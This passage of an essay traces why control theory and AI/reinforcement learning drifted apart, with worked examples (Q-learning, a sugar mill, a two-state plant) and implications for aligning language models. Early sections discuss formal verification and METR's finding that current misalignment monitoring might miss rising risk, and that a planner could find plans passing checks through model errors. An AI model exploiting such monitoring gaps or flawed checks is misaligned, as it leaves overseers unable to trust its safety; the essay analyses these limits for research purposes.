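Of these proposals, Guaranteed Safe AI has gained the most from recent progress. In 2024, formally proving even simple properties of software required scarce specialists. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems would take over this work, with a short, trustworthy program checking each proof. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems in mathematics, and nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. Proofs about neural networks remain harder, and the best certification tools of 2026 are still far from handling a large language model. But proofs about ordinary software and simple controllers are within reach.

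A proof covers only the statement someone chose to prove. It can show that a physical theory is mathematically consistent, for example, but only experiments can test whether nature follows the theory. A world model for alignment would need similar evidence about people, institutions and other AI systems, where experiments are much harder to do and their results may not stay true for long.

Easier proofs may even make a poor world model more dangerous. An AI system that can produce and verify thousands of plans a day will find the plans that pass because of the model's errors sooner than a system that can check only a few. A developer would then have to put the effort saved on verification into validation, comparing the model's predictions with what happens, especially for approved plans.

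AI developers' current safety assurances rest on tests, monitoring and argument, and outside evaluators have begun to examine them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

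In control terms, the plant was safe mostly because it was weak, and the sensors might not detect it becoming stronger. Millidge proposes starting from a reasonably well-aligned model and gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. If METR is right, the available evidence cannot confirm that Claude starts inside the region where feedback would keep it aligned. Nobody has yet measured how large that region is.

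## Why the two communities grew apart

Gaps like the missing stability margins in Perrier's proposal have several possible explanations. The fields may have separated before robust control existed, rewarded different kinds of work, or taught their students different parts of the subject. Robust control may also have had little to offer, because its methods start from a model of the plant and language models do not come with one. Most of the evidence is participants' testimony, so it helps to check each explanation against the dates and the cases.

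### Artificial intelligence leaves cybernetics

In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues founded cybernetics, which treated purposeful behaviour in animals and machines as feedback that reduces an error. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth summer project from which artificial intelligence took its name, deliberately avoided this tradition. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays about the field, McCarthy wrote that he chose the new name partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, told McCarthy that he had met Wiener but had not been influenced by him either. McCarthy was writing some thirty years after the event, but his account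 of his motive is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

The new field also had its own funding, which came from the American defence research agency ARPA through an office run by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. McCarthy thought progress would have been much slower if AI researchers had needed to persuade committees of physicists, mathematicians and electrical engineers.

The two groups used different mathematics as well. Control theorists relied on calculus and matrix algebra, which suit systems described by a fixed list of continuous variables. AI's founders wanted programs that could use language, prove theorems and make plans, so they turned to logic and search.

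This history explains why AI researchers in 1960 paid little attention to control, but it explains less about the later cases. Robust control took shape two decades after Dartmouth, so AI's founders could not have rejected it. Neural networks then brought AI back to calculus and matrices. Arthur Bryson and Y. C. Ho had published the backpropagation method for training them in a 1969 book on optimal control, and engineers were writing about "reinforcement learning control" by 1970. By the late 1980s the two fields again shared most of their mathematics, and some researchers tried to connect them.

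### What the early bridges carried

Sutton and colleagues first presented reinforcement learning as a form of adaptive control at the 1991 American Control Conference. They distinguished following a reference, where the main issue is stability, from optimal control, where the main issue is constrained optimisation. They conceded that reference-following methods had produced more reliable controllers for many applications, but they treated reinforcement learning as optimal control. They did so because the designer of a two-legged robot may be unable to specify every limb's path in advance, but can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage.

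Their main example was Q-learning, which estimates Q(x, a), the discounted future reward for taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to state x′, the learner makes the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[ r + γ max_b Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ]

where β is a step size and γ the discount factor. Christopher Watkins had proved that with finitely many states and actions and suitably shrinking steps, the estimates converge to the right values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The update is a form of dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of working backwards from future costs, with experience in place of a model.

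Learning without a model avoids model error only if the experience comes from the plant itself. Suppose a machine earns 2 points per step at high speed and 1 at low speed, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In a simulator where the machine never breaks, always running fast is worth 20 points and always running slowly is worth 10. If each fast step on the real machine has a 20 per cent chance of breaking it for good, running fast is worth only 7.1. Q-learning in the simulator will still converge to high speed, and more training there will not correct the mistake.

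Doyle's counterexample also did not apply to the problem Sutton and colleagues posed, because their learner observes the state exactly. Bradtke, who applied Q-learning to LQR at about the same time, was concerned that few convergence results existed for methods based on dynamic programming. Because LQR usually has good margins, a researcher would have had little reason to worry about robustness.

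Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis did more than anyone to give these methods a mathematical foundation, in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. They almost certainly knew about robustness, since they worked at the MIT laboratory that Athans had directed in the 1970s, and Bertsekas's 1971 doctoral thesis was about controlling systems whose uncertainty is described by a set. In a 1998 review of the book, Cybenko quotes Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's first impression of the machine learning methods as "ambitious, overly optimistic" and without firm foundation. After three years of study, they still thought this largely correct, but had come to believe that the methods could succeed on important problems.

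The methods were attractive because they could handle very large problems. Ten queues with ten possible lengths each have ten billion combined states, far too many for ordinary dynamic programming. In the overview *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (not the book of the same title), Bertsekas adds that simulation lets the methods treat systems that are hard to model but easy to simulate. He prefers to train before deployment, because a large plant in operation seldom supplies enough data, but he does not discuss what happens when the simulator is wrong.

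Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, an impressive early success of reinforcement learning, trained for months by playing against itself and nearly defeated the human world champion. Model error was not a concern, because a simulator can reproduce the rules of backgammon exactly. Researchers therefore adopted dynamic programming because it addressed the obstacle they faced, which was the number of states. The best robust control methods of the time were for linear systems, and a robust version of dynamic programming became practical only after 2000.

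### Simulators, benchmarks and certificates

The two fields came to reward different achievements. According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers work mostly in simulators and compare benchmark scores, while control researchers expect a proof that a physical system is stable or safe.

The weight given to failures can change which controller is better. Suppose a new controller improves each successful run by 1 per cent but fails once in 1,000 runs. On a benchmark where a failed run scores zero, it raises the average score by 0.9 per cent. If a failure instead cancels the benefit of 1,000 successful runs, the new controller wipes out about 99 per cent of the benefit of running the plant.

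Recht (2020), in *What We've Learned to Control*, contrasts 88.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with failure rates of about one in a billion for reliable autonomous systems. The two rates count different kinds of failure, such as misreading a photograph and losing an aircraft, but benchmarks of ImageNet's size are too small to measure such reliability in any case. A perfect score on ImageNet's usual 50,000 test images would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate was below about one in 17,000.

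Machine learning researchers would have borrowed more from control if performance were all that mattered. Recht compares two robots that learned to catch a ball in a cup. DeepMind's robot used deep reinforcement learning and two cameras, and it trained for three days with a wastepaper basket as the cup. Francesco Borrelli's robot used one camera, simple Newtonian physics and model predictive control, and mastered the standard toy. Recht was baffled that so few machine learning theorists studied the second method. The two demonstrations were not a controlled comparison, and a ball on a string is unusually easy to model. Still, some researchers evidently preferred a general method even when a specific one was available and worked better.

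Machine learning researchers have a serious defence of that preference. Richard Sutton, who had addressed the control engineers in 1991, later described a "bitter lesson" that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Two-legged robots are now one of the best examples. Developers routinely train humanoids in thousands of parallel simulations, without specifying each limb's path. Since 2020, many walking robots have learned with algorithms that estimate a value function, the approach associated with the Go program AlphaGo. Recht was therefore too sweeping when he wrote that year that this approach clearly did not work for robots. The defence is weaker on reliability, because success on a few published robots is little evidence about rare failures.

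Control engineers also face incentives that have little to do with proofs. Bitmead (2025) reports in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* that Alf Isaksson of the engineering company ABB suggests judging a control project by the final hotel bill of the engineers who install it. Control theorists have also had trouble getting their own methods adopted. Bitmead finds it sobering that so few adaptive controllers are in use outside telecommunications after decades of research.

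### What students learn

Recht's *At least it's an ethos?* describes robust control as difficult and "seldom taught". A week earlier, in *Maximum Principles* (23 February 2026), Recht wrote that machine learning students are instead taught to treat control as an optimisation problem, in which they write down a model and a goal and then run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Recht objects that this hides what happens once the feedback loop is closed and makes it hard to account for model error. Students taught this way learn the optimal control of the 1960s without learning about the failures that led to robust control.

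Those who try to learn the rest on their own also face a literature that is hard to read. In 2020 Recht called robust control "a rather encrypted literature", with plenty of mathematics but few clear statements of why a problem matters or what feedback cannot do. Recht credited conversations with Doyle about the state of that literature, so the criticism did not come only from outside the field.

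These are one professor's impressions, and Recht invited colleagues to correct the remark about Berkeley. MIT taught the margins of LQR in an introductory course in 2026, and Parrilo had lectured on robust control to machine learning students there in 2019. The lack of teaching may also be as much a result of the separation as a cause, since departments have less reason to offer courses that few students ask for. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the separation either. Robotics papers seldom calculate how many random tests a controller must pass, though this needs only school algebra.

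### Plants without models

Another explanation is that robust control does not fit the problem, because it needs a nominal model of the plant, the system being controlled. For a language model, the plant would include its users, the software it operates and the institutions around them, and nobody has equations for these.

Control engineers seldom start with a good model either. Bitmead quotes Karl Åström: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given." Building a model can take a lot of work, as it did for an Australian sugar mill in the 1990s. The mill crushed cane between rollers. Its old controllers adjusted the rollers' speed to manage the level of cane in the feed chute, and a flap at the chute's exit to manage the torque. These controllers reacted too slowly when the variety of cane changed.

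Engineers at a mill varied the speed by up to 30 per cent of its range and the flap by up to 20 per cent, fitted a model to the results and designed an LQG controller. It performed poorly because the data, collected under the old controllers, were informative only about slow changes. A second controller also failed, but it reacted faster, so running it produced better data. The engineers then fitted a new model and designed a third controller, which worked and reduced the mill's energy use.

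In the models, the flap had almost no effect on torque, which also contradicted the operators' understanding of the plant. To check, the engineers removed the feedback, moved the flap and watched for about eight minutes. The chute filled up, but the torque barely changed. The old controllers had worked only indirectly. When the chute level rose, the rollers sped up, which lowered the torque, and the lower torque opened the flap.

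Bitmead argues from such cases that learning from data assumes future data will resemble past data, but engineers install a controller to change how the plant behaves. Learning therefore suits steady processes with representative data and tolerable failures.

| Application | Method | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor that assesses froth in ore processing | Machine learning | Steady process, representative data, no danger from errors |
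| Motor in a small balancing robot | A simple model fitted to data | Nearly linear, little noise, so any sufficiently varied experiment would do |
| Sugar mill | Repeated experiments, models and controllers | Engineers replaced old data when a new controller changed the plant's behaviour |

The argument applies more strongly to learning from fixed records than to reinforcement learning, which collects new data as its policy changes. The sugar mill's engineers did much the same by hand, but they made only a few attempts and examined the data from each, while a reinforcement learner may need millions of attempts.

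A plant model can be useful without being complete. To suppress vibration in a helicopter, Bitmead and colleagues used a very simple model that was accurate mainly between 16 and 18 hertz, the range of the disturbance from the rotor. In principle, a model of the people who use a language model could be just as selective. But the helicopter's engineers knew which frequencies mattered and had a sensor that measured the vibration. Nobody has identified the corresponding features of human behaviour, and researchers still disagree about how to measure alignment.

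Even without a model, internet companies already run enormous feedback loops around people, as Recht points out. Their systems estimate the value of each possible choice from past data, show the user the one with the highest estimate, and repeat. This simple form of reinforcement learning earns a great deal of money, but Recht notes that many researchers blame it for misinformation and polarisation.

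Developers of language models cannot simply apply H-infinity control because they lack a usable model of the system, but this does little to explain the neglect of such methods in robotics, where usable models exist.

### Complaints on both sides

Recht criticises both cultures. AI researchers "just do stuff", fix bugs as they appear, and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Control theorists want people to learn advanced operator theory before they think about building anything. Recht has found it harder than expected to reach a middle ground.

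Bitmead is harsher about AI and warns of its "hucksters, shysters, touts and carnival barkers", but aims much of the argument at control researchers who have become enthusiastic about skipping the model. Bitmead also concedes that a mathematical guarantee follows only from its assumptions, and that engineers generally cannot verify all of them on a real plant.

Building a system before working out the mathematics works well when failures do little harm and appear quickly, as when a robot falls over in the laboratory. It works badly when failures take longer to appear, as with the adaptive controller whose gain drifted for 45 minutes before the loop failed. Working out the mathematics first delays useful systems and can still leave a bad assumption undetected. The sugar mill's engineers avoided both problems by treating each model as a guess and testing it on the plant.

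### Attempts to reconnect

MIT hosted the first Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in May 2019. MIT News' *IDSS hosts inaugural Learning for Dynamics and Control conference* quotes Ali Jadbabaie, one of the organisers, on the need to bring together machine learning, robotics and control theory. The programme included Manfred Morari, a pioneer of model predictive control, and Angela Schoellig, who spoke about safety guarantees for robots that learn, according to MIT's *L4DC* (2019). Delbruck, a researcher in Zurich, reports that the first two meetings attracted over 400 participants. Later in 2019, *From Self-Tuning Regulators to Reinforcement Learning and Back Again*, a tutorial at the main annual control conference, called it "imperative that control theorists join the conversation".

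The conference's stated goal was "to create a new community", which is somewhat different from connecting the two existing ones. Control researchers seem to have done more of the work. The *Proceedings of the 3rd Conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2021) had seven editors, Recht and six control researchers. Still, some of the work addressed the core of the older problem. The 2020 programme, listed in AIhub's *Learning for dynamics and control conference* (2020), included a talk by Anastasios Tsiamis, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas on how much data it takes to learn a Kalman filter for an unknown system. Tsiamis later contributed to the 2026 paper that calculated how much data a learner needs on plants like Doyle's.

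Each field also invited a speaker from the other in 2020. Recht gave a keynote at the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. The essay written for the keynote admits that years of research on LQR with unknown dynamics had mainly shown that engineers were already doing nearly as well as possible with certainty equivalence, which they had used since the mid-1960s, for satellites among other things. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the control theorist Jeff Shamma gave *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*. Robustness was one of the talk's main concepts, but its applications were in game theory and systems with several learners, not the safety of deployed policies.

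Invitations and attendance are weak evidence of influence. Counting citations in each direction would be better, especially if the count separated papers cited for their methods from those cited only as background in an introduction. Individual cases suggest that people who work in both fields matter a great deal. Matni, for example, worked on coarse-ID control, learned sensors and action chunking, all of which took ideas directly from control.

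### The driver and the engineer

In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues, including Matni and Doyle, make the clearest proposal for dividing the work between reinforcement learning and robust control. They compare reinforcement learning to a racing driver, who gets the best out of the car on the track, and robust control to the engineer who designs the car, chooses its sensors, actuators and computers, and works out what has gone wrong when performance drops. They argue that robust control may already have influenced practice more by exposing the limits of a plant than by supplying controllers.

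Their example has two states, one input and random disturbances w₁ and w₂:

x₁(t+1) = (1 + α)x₁(t) + u(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t) + w₂(t)

The input pushes both states equally, so the controller can influence the difference between them only through α. If α is zero, noise makes this difference wander without limit and no controller can stop it. If α is large, x₁ grows very quickly. The table gives the lowest possible average of x₁² + x₂² + u² for disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.4.

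| α | Lowest possible cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | The input can barely change the difference between the states |
| 0.6 | 4 | None |
| 8 | 40 | Without control, x₁ grows ninefold at each step |

Bernat and colleagues tried certainty equivalence and policy gradient, and both came close to the lowest possible cost in all three cases. But a developer who saw a cost of 40 would not know it was optimal, and might keep looking for a better algorithm when the plant needed another actuator. Policy gradient provides no model for diagnosing the problem.

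A fitted model can help with the diagnosis, but with little data it can be dangerously misleading. When α was 0.02, many of the early controllers with the lowest predicted costs made the real plant unstable. An error in the sign of α is enough to cause this, because a controller u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ can stabilise the plant only if k₂ has the opposite sign to α. If noise in the data changes the estimate from 0.02 to −0.02, the model predicts a cost of 7, far below the true optimum of 40, and the resulting controller destabilises the plant.

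The experiment is good evidence for having an engineer, but it does not show that robust control can do the job from data alone. Bernat and colleagues leave open how to get an early warning that the plant itself is at fault. In this example, a second actuator that moved only x₂ would remove the difficulty at α = 0.02. Bitmead describes a similar choice in industry. Researchers developed active controllers for combustion oscillations in engines, but the products used passive resonators built into the combustor. For a language model, the comparable engineering decisions include which tools it may use, how much damage a mistake can do and what its developers can observe.
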